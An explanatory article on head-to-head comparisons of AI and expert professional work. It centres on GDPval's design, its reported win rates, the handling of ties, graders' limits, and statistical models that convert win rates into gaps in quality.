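# Win rates of AI work against expert work, and the limits of the people who grade it

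## How AI work and expert work are compared side by side

A head-to-head comparison tests how well an AI system does professional work. The system and a human expert do the same task, and another member of the profession decides which result is better without knowing which is which. Researchers repeat this over many tasks, and the AI's win rate is the share in which the grader prefers its work. The best-known such test is GDPval, which the AI company OpenAI released in September 2025 and which covers 44 occupations. It is still in use. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026) relates gains on GDPval to growth in how much businesses use the company's newer models.

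### One task from request to verdict

The procedure is easiest to see in a single case. The one that follows is invented, though its parts are the same as GDPval's.

A manager at an investment firm might ask for a two-page summary of the office market over the last quarter, for a client meeting on Thursday. The client, a small pension fund, owns shares in several European office landlords. The summary should include one chart and end with a view on whether the fund should reduce its holding. The manager provides a spreadsheet of rents and vacancy rates in twelve cities, the summary the client received a quarter earlier, and the firm's template. Real requests are much like this. In one, shown on the conference poster for *GDPval*, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write a procedure for handling reservations, as a branded PDF, working from one Word file of steps and another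 of screenshots.

A deliverable is the finished work that a task asks for, such as a market summary, a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. The AI's deliverable is compared with an expert's, which is called the reference deliverable, or reference for short. In GDPval, the person who wrote the request also produced the reference, according to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025). Other test makers have chosen differently. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design and interpret experiments, at least two experts attempt every task and the best attempt becomes the expert baseline. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, keeps the work of GDPval's unaided experts as its main reference and adds a second one from experts who worked with AI.

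The AI system gets the same request and files as the expert and writes its own two pages. In GDPval it has one attempt, and it cannot ask the manager what the client already knows or get comments on a first draft.

A grader then compares the deliverables. For the market summary, this would be another analyst, who reads the request, opens the files and reads two documents marked only A and B. Summary A has its vacancy figures right and makes a firm recommendation, but its chart is cramped and hard to read. Summary B is better laid out and covers more of the cities, but it hedges on the recommendation and in one place gives Prague's vacancy rate as Warsaw's. The grader has to weigh these differences, pick one summary and write down the reasons. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that a comparison took graders over an hour on average. Another analyst might well have picked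 the other summary, and graders often disagree.

Blinding means hiding the authorship of each piece of work from the grader. A grader who knew that a machine had produced the work might mark it down out of distrust, or up out of surprise that a machine could do it at all. Removing names from the files mostly prevents this, but style can still reveal the author. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but left style and content unchanged, and they warn that graders may sometimes have guessed the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Anthropic's Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

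The grader judges the AI deliverable to be better than the reference (a win), as good as the reference (a tie) or worse (a loss). If ten tasks end in five wins, two ties and three losses, the win rate is 50% and the win-or-tie rate is 70%. Both rates are correct, but a reader shown only the first could get quite a different impression from a reader shown only the second. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes GDPval results, charts the win rate by default and offers the win-or-tie rate as an alternative.

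### Answer keys, rubrics and comparisons

Expert comparison is one of three common ways to score what an AI system produces. The cheapest is the answer key, a list of correct answers set in advance by the test's makers. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, which a computer can mark in seconds. Early tests of AI in law mostly used answer keys too, with models answering multiple-choice questions or sorting legal texts under fixed labels (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *JudgmentBench*). A grader could use an answer key to check whether the market summary has Prague's vacancy rate right, but not to settle whether its advice to the pension fund is sensible.

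Tests with answer keys give the clearest example of a ceiling, which is the highest score a measure can give. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, scored 100% on that year's AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. A far better mathematician would also have scored 100%, so the test can't measure improvement beyond that point.

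A rubric is a checklist of features that a good deliverable should have and, usually, faults it should avoid. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains rubrics for 1,100 questions in law and finance. For each question, a professional wrote between 10 and 30 criteria. Each criterion is a yes-or-no statement about one thing and carries a weight between −10 and 10. A weight of 8 or more marks a point without which the answer fails, while weights of 1 to 3 go to details that are nice to have. Negative weights go to faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code. A rubric for the market summary might award 9 points for correct vacancy figures, 6 for a recommendation that follows from them and 2 for a look back at the previous quarter, and subtract 8 for advice that breaks the fund's own investment rules. The grader checks each criterion and adds up the points,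 so anyone who doubts the total can look up which points the summary missed.

A grader comparing two pieces of work doesn't need a list of what a good one contains, because the only question is which is better. The verdict involves no fixed standard, so a market summary can win even when both are poor. *Joules-to-GDP* notes that its own comparisons with experts' deliverables give relative judged quality and do not establish absolute quality. Judging fitness for use, such as whether a firm could send the winning summary to its client, takes a different kind of test. In the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which sets AI systems freelance projects, evaluators look at the brief and a human deliverable, then decide whether the AI's work would be accepted as a finished job in a realistic freelance setting.

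The methods also mix. GDPval's task writers drew up detailed rubrics to make the grading more consistent, though its headline numbers come from comparisons.

### Why open-ended work often goes to comparison

Professional work is open-ended when many different deliverables could all be good. Two analysts might write market summaries that recommend opposite things, and the client might reasonably be happy with either, so an answer key wouldn't work. A rubric is still possible, but it is hard to write because experienced people recognise good work more easily than they can list what makes it good. This problem is worst in fields like design, where, as the *Remote Labor Index* notes, a deliverable can satisfy a rubric and still fall short of professional standards.

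People who write rubrics also disagree about what belongs in them. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three annotators who had graded at business schools each wrote their own rubrics for open-ended questions about business cases. They often gave different partial credit to the same answer.

An older argument for side-by-side comparison comes from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that people can compare two things more reliably than they can rate one by itself. Education researchers have since applied the idea to marking essays. If Thurstone was right, a grader who can't say whether the market summary deserves 71 points or 78 may still see quickly that it is better than the one it is compared with.

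Yang and colleagues tested this with lawyers. They had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, answer 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, by instructing it to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including depth of analysis and precision. Then 51 practising lawyers judged the answers, using a rubric on some tasks and comparing pairs on others. Because the researchers had set the order of quality, they could check which method recovered it. When they pooled the lawyers' verdicts on each task, the average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores (1 is a perfect match, 0 no relation). Single judgements were much noisier under either method. Lawyers picked the better answer in 66.9% of single comparisons, and pairs of rubric scores identified it 54.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The median comparison took just under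 two minutes, and the median rubric score took nearly five.

This is good evidence that comparison suits such work, but it is weaker than it looks from the first pair of numbers, because the better answers were usually longer. Yang and colleagues collected 300 further comparisons with the lengths reversed, and estimated that about two-thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better answers was associated with length. They note that a careful legal answer may need more words, so the figure is not a pure measure of bias. They also say that these rubrics may have been a poor fit for the differences in quality they had created. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, cites work on US exams in which comparing pairs with a rubric did only as well as ordinary rubric scoring.

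Akyürek and colleagues object to rankings based on people's preferences, such as those from public websites where visitors vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They find the scores noisy, coarse, hard to interpret and not grounded in expertise. Part of this objection does not apply when experts make the comparison and give written reasons. But a win rate, unlike a rubric, still does not show which points a deliverable got right and which it missed.

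### From winning comparisons to being better than experts

Most people who quote a win rate also draw a broader conclusion from it. Axios ran the headline *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) based on a win-or-tie rate of 47.6% for the best model on GDPval, which is less than half even with ties counted in the AI's favor. Less than three months later, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 "outperforms industry professionals" at well-specified knowledge work, based on a win-or-tie rate of 70.9%. The win rate without ties was 49.8%, so about one comparison in five was a tie. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* gives a win-or-tie rate of 84.9% for a later model.

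The argument in such statements is that AI deliverables win most comparisons with experts' deliverables, so AI is better at the work than experts are. That conclusion relies on four premises that usually go unstated, so a win rate can be an accurate count of verdicts and still not support it.

1. The tasks represent the work. The analyst who wrote the market summary also spends the week on the phone to clients, chasing missing figures and deciding who needs a summary in the first place. Somebody who concludes from the summaries that AI is the better analyst is assuming that the tasks in the test stand in fairly for the rest of the job. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts in each occupation rate how representative GDPval's tasks were of real work, and the average over the full set was 4.43 out of 5.

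2. The reference represents the profession. What the AI beat was one summary, by one analyst, perhaps on a bad day. The conclusion is about analysts in general, or about good ones, and it holds only if that summary is a fair sample of what they produce. Test makers do not all assume as much. *Joules-to-GDP* uses the experts' deliverables from GDPval as meaningful points of reference without taking them to be free of errors, and the rule in *TasteVal* of keeping the best of several attempts sets the bar higher than a single attempt would.

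3. The verdict tracks quality. The grader preferred summary B, and the inference requires that B really was the better summary for the pension fund. If the grader chose it for its layout or its length, and would have chosen differently after checking every figure against the spreadsheet, then the win is a fact about the grader's preferences and only loosely one about the work.

4. The scale has room at the top. This premise bears less on whether AI is better than on how much better it is, and on whether it is still improving. A rising win rate can register progress only while there are comparisons left to win. Patwardhan and colleagues list the lack of an "upper limit" among GDPval's advantages, on the grounds that testers could replace the human reference with increasingly strong models and keep on comparing.

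## GDPval: its design and its results

GDPval is named after gross domestic product because its makers used economic statistics to choose which work to test. How strongly its scores support the claim that AI is better than experts depends on that choice, the experts who supplied the reference work, and how graders compared that work with the AI's.

### How OpenAI chose the work

Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024, including finance, healthcare, manufacturing and government. In each sector, they looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. The published list has only four for retail trade, so there are 44 occupations in all, which together earn about $3 trillion a year.

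An occupation counts as "mostly digital" if digital tasks make up at least 60% of its work, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. The researchers took each occupation's tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, label each task as digital or not. Up to 40% of a qualifying occupation can therefore be work that GDPval never samples. Registered nurses and supervisors of police and detectives both qualified, but for nurses, GDPval can test a written care plan and not bedside care.

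People who had worked in each occupation wrote its tasks. They needed at least four years' experience and had 14 on average. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited them through LinkedIn and direct approaches, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada. About one applicant in ten got through the interview, background check, training and quiz. Because the researchers looked for a record of promotion and management responsibility, these experts were probably better than the average member of their profession, which makes their deliverables a fairly demanding standard.

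It is less clear how hard the experts tried. According to OpenAI, some of the deliverables are real work and others are similar pieces made for the test. An expert recreating a report for an hourly fee may take less care than one whose client is waiting for it.

About two-thirds of the requests come with files to work from. The expert who wrote each task estimated how long it takes, and other members of the occupation checked the estimate. The researchers then multiplied it by the occupation's median hourly wage to value the task. In the set that OpenAI published, the median task takes 5 hours and is worth about $175. The longest takes 100 hours, and the most expensive is worth $4,114. A few large tasks pull the average time up, but by how much is uncertain, because Patwardhan and colleagues give an average of 9.5 hours in their summary of the tasks and 404 minutes, a little under 7 hours,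 in their cost calculation.

Writers first had to complete a practice task to a reviewer's satisfaction. An AI model then screened each submission for obvious faults, such as a missing file or a task that looked like it would take only five minutes. Next, a generalist reviewed the task, followed by a member of the occupation. A third expert then worked with the writer until the task was good enough. Each task had at least three human reviews, and the average was five.

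The reviewer from the occupation had to confirm that a colleague could do the task with only the material supplied. This makes the test fairer, but it also excludes the many tasks that depend on knowing the client or whom to ask. Experts later judged 89% of the published tasks to be about as clear and detailed as real requests, and only 8% to be underspecified.

The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published the requests and files for 220 of them, five per occupation, and the 2025 results come from these. The published tasks cover 26 of the 41 general work activities in O*NET, but only 208 of the 1,470 more specific tasks that the researchers counted, about 14%.

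### Nine verdicts on every task

Each AI model did each of the 220 tasks three times, and three graders compared each attempt with the expert's deliverable, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour, so grading one model took about as long as one person works in a year, and the 2025 study covered seven models. Patwardhan and colleagues also built an AI grader, mainly because grading by experts takes so long, but they do not regard it as a full substitute for the experts.

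The graders had to pass a questionnaire about their field, and none of the researchers graded. Patwardhan and colleagues write in their October 2025 preprint that they asked graders to rank "two or more" deliverables at a time, so the graders didn't always compare just one pair.

Repeating the attempts reduces the effect of a lucky or unlucky run by the model, and using several graders reduces the effect of one person's taste (two graders of the same deliverable agreed about 71% of the time). Neither method corrects for a weak reference, which can give the AI nine wins because all nine verdicts on a task involve the same expert's deliverable. The 1,980 verdicts therefore rest on 220 pieces of human work, and a score for lawyers or pharmacists rests on five. Patwardhan and colleagues report results for single occupations, but with so few tasks these are best read as rough indications.

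The blinding was also imperfect, because graders could recognize a model's work by its style. In addition, more than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares where characters had failed to display, and a grader who saw a few of these might have learned to recognize them as a sign of a model's work. Patwardhan and colleagues do not estimate how often graders guessed the source or say whether this changed any verdicts.

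The models did not all work under the same conditions. OpenAI's models ran through its programming interface, with web search and a tool for running code. Claude, Gemini and Grok ran through their makers' own apps, which handled files more reliably. The aim was to let each model perform as well as possible, which seems reasonable for comparing AI with experts, but the different setups make small gaps between companies' models harder to interpret.

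### The results in 2025

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, reached 38.8%, and its win rate without ties was 35.5%.

The trend attracted as much attention as the scores themselves. Patwardhan and colleagues list four OpenAI models, with GPT-4o at 12.5%, o4-mini at 29.1%, o3 at 35.2% and GPT-5 at 39.0%, and describe the improvement as roughly linear over time. OpenAI wrote in one place in its announcement that performance had more than doubled from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and in another that it had more than tripled, which matches the listed figures.

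Results varied by sector and by task length. The strongest models came close to parity with experts in government, retail trade and wholesale trade, while every model scored low in some other sectors. Models did best on tasks that take an expert up to two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. The overall win rate therefore depends on the mix of tasks, and the same models would probably have scored lower if OpenAI had collected more week-long projects and fewer short ones. Win rates may fall with length because long tasks give an AI more chances to go wrong, and because they give the expert more time to produce something good while the AI still has only one attempt.

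Letting GPT-5 reason for longer raised its score by up to 6.1 percentage points. Patwardhan and colleagues gained another 5 points by combining a longer prompt, which included instructions to check files before submitting them, with better tools and a step in which a second copy of GPT-5 picked the best of four attempts. These gains are about as large as some of the gaps between successive models, so a GDPval score depends on how a model is run as well as on the model itself.

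GDPval appeared as a preprint in October 2025 and was published in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The headline numbers are the same in both versions. The preprint stated that models had matched or beaten experts in "just over half the tasks", which contradicted its own figure of 47.6%, and the published version corrects this to "just under half". The published version also credits GPT-5 with following instructions well, where the preprint credited it with accuracy. The new abstract describes the tasks more precisely, as "digital knowledge-work tasks" instead of just "tasks".

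### What the tasks leave out

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the test is narrow. It covers work that a person can do alone at a computer and hand over as a file. They left out manual work and tasks that require personal data, a company's own software, communication between people, or a lot of unwritten know-how. Each request is complete from the start, and the AI gets one attempt. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who might have to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach, whereas the GDPval task begins after that decision, with a request for the brief.

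In one experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where in the files to find particular data, how to approach the problem, and what format the deliverable should have. Expert graders again compared GPT-5's work with the human deliverables. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter requests and had particular trouble working out the missing context.

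The experiment used an earlier version of the published set, so its scores can't be compared with the main ones. It also doesn't show how a human would have done with the same shortened request. An expert's work would probably have been worse too, although in an office the expert could have asked for the missing details. The model was GPT-5, and later models may be much better at filling gaps. The experiment does show that part of GPT-5's performance depended on work the task writer had already done. For the market summary, that would include knowing which twelve cities matter to the pension fund, and that the fund wants a view on its holding, not just a description of the market.

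GDPval's results could overstate or understate how well AI would do a whole job. The clear requests and self-contained files favour the AI, but allowing only one attempt works against it, since most people who use AI at work look at a draft and ask for changes. Patwardhan and colleagues do not try to estimate the net effect. They warn that people could misuse the results to make premature claims about job replacement, and state that they don't intend the results to inform hiring or firing decisions.

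### The "try once, then fix it" calculation

A win rate does not directly measure whether using the AI would save time, which an employer is likely to want to know. OpenAI announced that models could complete GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. That comparison counts only the model's running time and fees, and OpenAI noted that it leaves out the human work of checking and using the result.

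Patwardhan and colleagues worked through a more realistic case. An expert gives the task to the AI once and reviews what comes back. If it is good enough, the expert uses it. If it isn't, the expert does the whole task by hand. The expected time per task is

T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the time the model takes, R is the time the expert spends on review, H is the time the expert would need to do the task unaided, and w is the chance that the AI's deliverable is good enough. The researchers use the model's score against the human references for w.

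For GPT-5, H was 404 minutes, R was 109 minutes and w was 39.0%. The model was about 90 times faster than the expert, so M was about 4.5 minutes. That gives

T = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

against 404 minutes without the AI. The expert works about 1.12 times faster, or saves 44 minutes on a task of nearly seven hours. The same sum in dollars has $361 for the expert's unaided work, $86 for review and less than a dollar for the model. It comes to about $307, which makes the work 1.18 times cheaper. The factor of 90 has shrunk to 1.12 because the model's own time hardly matters, and nearly all of the cost lies in checking the deliverable and redoing the ones that fail.

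The expert always spends M + R but avoids spending H only when the deliverable is good enough, so using the AI saves time only if w × H is greater than M + R. With these figures, w must be above about 28%. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have made the expert slower, and o4-mini, at 29.1%, would have made little difference.

Patwardhan and colleagues also consider an expert who keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough. The expected time is then (M + R) / w, which for GPT-5 is 291 minutes, or 1.39 times faster than working unaided. This formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. On a task the model can't do, the expert would keep reviewing failed attempts indefinitely.

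The weak point in this calculation is w, which the researchers define as how often graders rated the AI deliverable better than the human one. Its value of 39.0% is almost exactly the win-or-tie rate that OpenAI later listed for GPT-5, so it seems to include ties. Using the win rate without ties, 35.5%, lowers the gain in speed from 1.12 to 1.08. More importantly, the formula is too hard on the AI in one respect, because a deliverable can lose to an excellent human one and still be good enough to use. When other experts re-examined GPT-5's losses, they most often judged its work "acceptable but subpar".

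It is too generous in another respect. The published ratios match the product of the average w and the average H, yet models won least often on the longest tasks, where a success saves the most time. Suppose half of all tasks take one hour and half take twelve, and the AI's work is good enough 60% of the time on the short ones and 18% of the time on the long ones. The average w is 39% and the average task takes six and a half hours, so multiplying the averages gives a saving of 152 minutes per task before review. The actual saving is 83 minutes, less than the 109 minutes that review takes. These numbers are invented, and the effect in GDPval may be smaller, but it goes in the same direction.

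The review time is uncertain too. Patwardhan and colleagues took it from graders who were new to each task and had to read the request and files first. Someone checking work on a job they already know would probably be quicker. The researchers also point out that they leave out the time spent checking the human's work, although offices usually check it, and the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which in some fields could outweigh all the time saved.

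Putting a later model into the formula changes the result, though less than its score might suggest. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 worked more than 11 times as fast as experts, or at most about 37 minutes per task, and won or tied 70.9% of the time. If the other figures are unchanged, the expert finishes in about 264 minutes, roughly 1.5 times faster than unaided. Even an instant AI whose work was always good enough would make the expert only 3.7 times faster, because the 109 minutes of review would remain. For models with high scores, faster review would save more time than a further rise in the win rate.

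### The scores since 2025

OpenAI has published GDPval scores with several of its model releases. The table lists the main scores and when each was published.

| Model | Reported | Win-or-tie rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% | – |
| GPT-5 | December 2025 | 38.8% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 74.1% | 60.0% |
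| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% | – |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 82.0% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | – |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 82.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% | – |

The largest jump in the win-or-tie rate, 32.1 points, came between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and more than half of it consisted of ties. The win rate rose by only 14.3 points, while the share of ties rose from about 3% of comparisons to about 21%. Perhaps GPT-5.2 often produced work that graders couldn't distinguish from the expert's. A change in how graders used the tie option would have had the same effect, and OpenAI does not discuss the difference. It also lists a score of 61.0% for GPT-5.2 under the label "no ties", so the model can appear to win half, three-fifths or seven-tenths of its comparisons, depending on the figure quoted.

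For the 2026 models, OpenAI reports only the combined rate of wins and ties, both in *Introducing GPT‑5.4* and in the headline table for GPT‑5.5. Experts' deliverables beat GPT‑5.5's in about 15% of comparisons, but the table doesn't show how many of the rest were wins for GPT‑5.5 and how many were ties. If the share of ties had stayed at GPT‑5.2's level, GPT‑5.5 would have won about 64% of comparisons.

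OpenAI attributed the GPT-5.2 result to "expert human judges". Its descriptions of the GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 results cover the tasks and scores but do not say who did the grading. Human experts may well have continued to do it, but a model grader existed by then and is far cheaper than a year of experts' time for each model. The 2026 figures would therefore be easier to rely on if OpenAI had stated who or what graded the work.

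Other things changed along with the models. OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 at a slightly higher reasoning setting than GPT-5.2, and the 2025 experiments had found that raising this setting can add several points. It also put "a particular focus" on improving GPT-5.4's spreadsheets, presentations and documents, which many GDPval tasks ask for. OpenAI had found in 2025 that further training of an experimental GPT-5 could raise its GDPval score, and the 220 requests have been public since then. Better spreadsheets are still a real improvement, but GDPval scores may have risen faster than the quality of the models' office work in general.

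Even so, a rise from 38.8% to 84.9% is much too large for a change of settings to explain. The differences between recent models are much smaller. GPT-5.5 is 1.9 points ahead of GPT-5.4, and both of the 2026 Pro versions, which OpenAI sells for the most demanding work, score slightly below the standard versions. If these scores still come from 220 tasks, a different choice of tasks could easily move a result by a point or two, so the order of the top models is uncertain.

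Patwardhan and colleagues report on their ICLR poster that the best model wins or ties roughly 74% of the time, which is consistent with GPT-5.2 Pro. The published paper still has the 2025 results, in which AI is slightly short of parity.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* has a similar name but is a separate ranking. It rates models with Elo scores, the kind used in chess, and fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866. That score compares it with other models and is not a win rate against human experts.

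When OpenAI released its next generation of models in September 2026, the tables in its *GPT-6 Astra* contained no GDPval score for the new model or any rival. They covered professional work with other tests, including AutomationBench, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, and Agents' Last Exam, on which it scored 59.3%. OpenAI gives no reason for the omission. It had not abandoned GDPval, since it was still relating GDPval gains to business use in December. But GDPval scores were already near 85%, which left a new model little room to show improvement, while on AutomationBench GPT-6 Astra more than doubled the previous model's 18.1%.

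## What a win rate measures and why it stops at 100%

GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate of 84.9% is about 15 points below the maximum of 100%. How much a model could improve within those 15 points depends on what the rate measures, including how it counts ties.

### Ties and the score for an even match

The win rate counts only wins, the win-or-tie rate counts a tie as a full win, and some researchers count a tie as half a win. An AI that wins 40% of comparisons, ties 10% and loses 50% therefore scores 40%, 50% or 45%. Excluding ties and dividing wins by wins plus losses gives 44.4%.

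How ties are counted can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A wins 45% of its comparisons and ties 5%, while model B wins 35% and ties 25%. A leads by 10 points on win rate, but B leads by 10 points on win-or-tie rate. If ties get half credit, both score 47.5%.

GDPval has a milder case of this. GPT-5.2 Pro is 10 points ahead of GPT-5.2 if only wins count and 3 points ahead if ties count too. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Epoch AI's Brand and Burnham (2026) prefer the combined rate, because on some tasks the expert's work may leave so little room for improvement that even an excellent AI could only tie. That is a fair reason, but the combined rate counts a tie as much as a win, so a model that tied every comparison would score 100% without ever beating the expert.

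Ties also change which score represents parity. If the AI and the experts were equally good and graders called 21% of comparisons ties, each side would win 39.5%. Parity would then be a win rate of 39.5% or a win-or-tie rate of 60.5%. It would be 50% only if ties counted as half a win. GPT-5.2's win rate of 49.8% was well above parity, though it looks like an even match. Claude Opus 4.1's win-or-tie rate of 47.6% was below parity however many of its comparisons were ties.

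### How often, but not by how much

A win rate measures how often graders prefer the AI's work to the expert's, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one. Suppose someone could reliably score deliverables out of 100, and graders always preferred the one with the higher score. An AI that beat the expert by one point on every task would have a win rate of 100%. An AI that beat the expert by 20 points on 60% of tasks and lost by one point on the rest would have a win rate of 60%, but most employers would prefer it because its average lead would be 11.6 points.

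Losses have the same problem, and it can matter more there. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to re-examine the comparisons GPT-5 had lost. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning that the work would have done harm in real use, for instance through a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. Another 26% or so were for work that was bad but not dangerous. The win rate counts each of these losses the same as one where a sound report lacked some helpful detail.

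Pooling the verdicts also hides how the AI's wins are spread across tasks. GDPval has nine verdicts per model on each task, and a rate of 60% could mean that the AI won all nine on 60% of the tasks and none on the others, or that it won five or six out of nine on every task. In the first case, a manager would want to know which tasks the AI is good at and give it only those. In the second, the AI is slightly ahead on every task and the graders keep disagreeing.

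### From rates to gaps in quality

To convert the AI's win rate into a measure of how far ahead it is, we have to assume something about why verdicts vary. Thurstone, the psychologist who argued for side-by-side comparison, set out the standard way to do this in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He starts from the observation that people who compare the same two things repeatedly don't always give the same answer. He supposes that each thing has a typical perceived quality, S, and that an observer's perceptions of it vary around S in a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ. The observer prefers whichever item seems better at that moment.

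If the two items have typical qualities S₁ and S₂, the law is

S₁ − S₂ = x × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here r is the correlation between the two perceptions, and x is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a normal curve has the observed share of wins below it. For a share of 85%, x is 1.04. Thurstone's simplest version, which he called Case V, assumes that the two spreads are equal and the correlation is zero. With the common spread as the unit, the square root becomes √2, and

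S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 × x

A win rate of 85% therefore implies a gap of about 1.5 standard deviations. For comparison, a randomly chosen American man is taller than a randomly chosen American woman about 92% of the time, which implies a gap of 2 standard deviations, or a little over five inches.

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a different formula in 1952. Each item has a positive "worth", π, and the probability that item 1 beats item 2 is

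P(1 beats 2) = π₁ / (π₁ + π₂)

An item with three times the worth of its rival wins three times for every loss, or 75% of the time. In *Paired Comparisons*, a review of the field, Bradley (1982) credits the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with having the idea first, in 1929, for chess. Chess players still use a version of it in Elo ratings. An Elo rating is the logarithm of worth, scaled so that a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, and any gap can be converted to a win rate. Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on its GDPval-AA v2 ranking, so on this scale Astra would win about 44% of comparisons between the two.

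The table converts some win rates under both models, ignoring ties.

| Win rate | Gap in standard deviations (Thurstone, Case V) | Odds of winning (Bradley–Terry) | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 1.5 to 1 | 70 |
| 75% | 0.95 | 3 to 1 | 191 |
| 85% | 1.47 | 5.7 to 1 | 301 |
| 95% | 2.33 | 19 to 1 | 512 |
| 99% | 3.29 | 99 to 1 | 798 |
| 99.9% | 4.37 | 999 to 1 | 1,200 |

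Bradley notes that Thurstone's model and the Bradley-Terry model give very similar results in practice, which is true for win rates in the middle of the range but not for those near 100%. When an AI's win rate rises from 85% to 99.9%, its estimated lead over the experts roughly triples under Thurstone's model and quadruples under Bradley-Terry. Finding out which is closer to the truth would take a great many comparisons at very high win rates, so an estimate of how far ahead an AI with a 99.9% win rate is depends partly on the choice of formula.

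For a win rate against experts, the standard deviation measures how much the quality of the deliverables, as graders see it, varies from one comparison to the next. Some of that variation is in the work itself, and some comes from inconsistency among the graders. If OpenAI hired less careful graders, the standard deviation would grow and the same AI would win less often against the same experts. A gap of 1.5 standard deviations therefore applies only to a particular set of tasks, experts and graders.

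### What the conversion assumes

The gaps in the table are only as good as the assumptions behind them, and comparisons of AI with experts strain several of these.

A win rate depends on how much the quality of each side's work varies, as well as on the average gap between them. Thurstone's 1927 paper *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three specimens, A, B and C, in which judges' perceptions of B vary 1.5 times as much as those of A, and their perceptions of C vary 1.5 times as much as those of B. B beats A 71% of the time and C beats B equally often, but the gap between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B. AI work may well vary more than experts' work, with excellent deliverables alongside a few that are unusable. If an AI's average quality is one standard deviation of the experts' work above theirs, it wins 76% of the time when its work varies as much as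 theirs, but only 62% when it varies three times as much. A developer could therefore raise the win rate by 14 points by making the AI as consistent as the experts, without improving its average quality. If the AI is behind the experts on average, more variation instead raises its win rate towards 50%.

The assumption of zero correlation is also doubtful. Thurstone points out that a judge in a generous mood will think better of both specimens, which correlates the two perceptions. A vague request or a messy spreadsheet can also create correlation by making both the AI's deliverable and the expert's worse. With a correlation of 0.5, a win rate of 85% implies a gap of 1.04 standard deviations instead of 1.47. The AI that beats the expert by one point on every task is the extreme case, because the quality of its work is perfectly correlated with the quality of the expert's. Case V would convert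 its win rate of 100% into an infinite gap, although its true lead is one point.

Thurstone treats the bell curve as part of the definition of his scale when one person judges the same pair many times, but as an assumption when a group judges. He considered the assumption safe only if the group is not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about some feature of the specimens. He tested this the following year in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928), which asked 239 University of Chicago students which of two nationalities they would rather associate with, for all 210 pairs of 21 groups. Thurstone worked out a scale value for each group and used these values to predict the percentage of students who would prefer one group to the other in each pair. The predictions were off by 3 points on average, close to the difference of about 2 points found when the same students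 judged the same pair twice. The worst fit was for Jews, with an average error of 6 points. About 15% of the students were Jewish, prejudice was common among the others, and Thurstone suspected that opinions of Jews had two peaks instead of one. Graders of professional work could divide in a similar way if, say, half of them thought a client memo should never contain bullet points.

An average error of 3 points matters little in the middle of the scale. At a win rate of 60%, it changes the implied gap by about a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction, but at 96%, it means the gap could be anywhere from 2.1 to 3.3 standard deviations.

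Neither basic model allows ties, but Bradley describes two extensions that do. In Rao and Kupper's 1967 version, a grader calls a tie whenever the difference seems smaller than some threshold. GPT-5.2 won 49.8% of its comparisons and lost 29.1%, and the model fitted to these figures implies that it would win 60.9% of the time if graders had to choose. If OpenAI's "no ties" score of 61.0% means that graders had to pick a winner, the model fits it very closely. Davidson's 1970 version, in which ties become rarer as two items grow further apart, implies 63.1%. On the Case V scale, GPT-5.2 is level with the experts if ties count as losses, 0.78 standard deviations ahead if they count as wins, and about 0.4 ahead using the 61% forced-choice figure.

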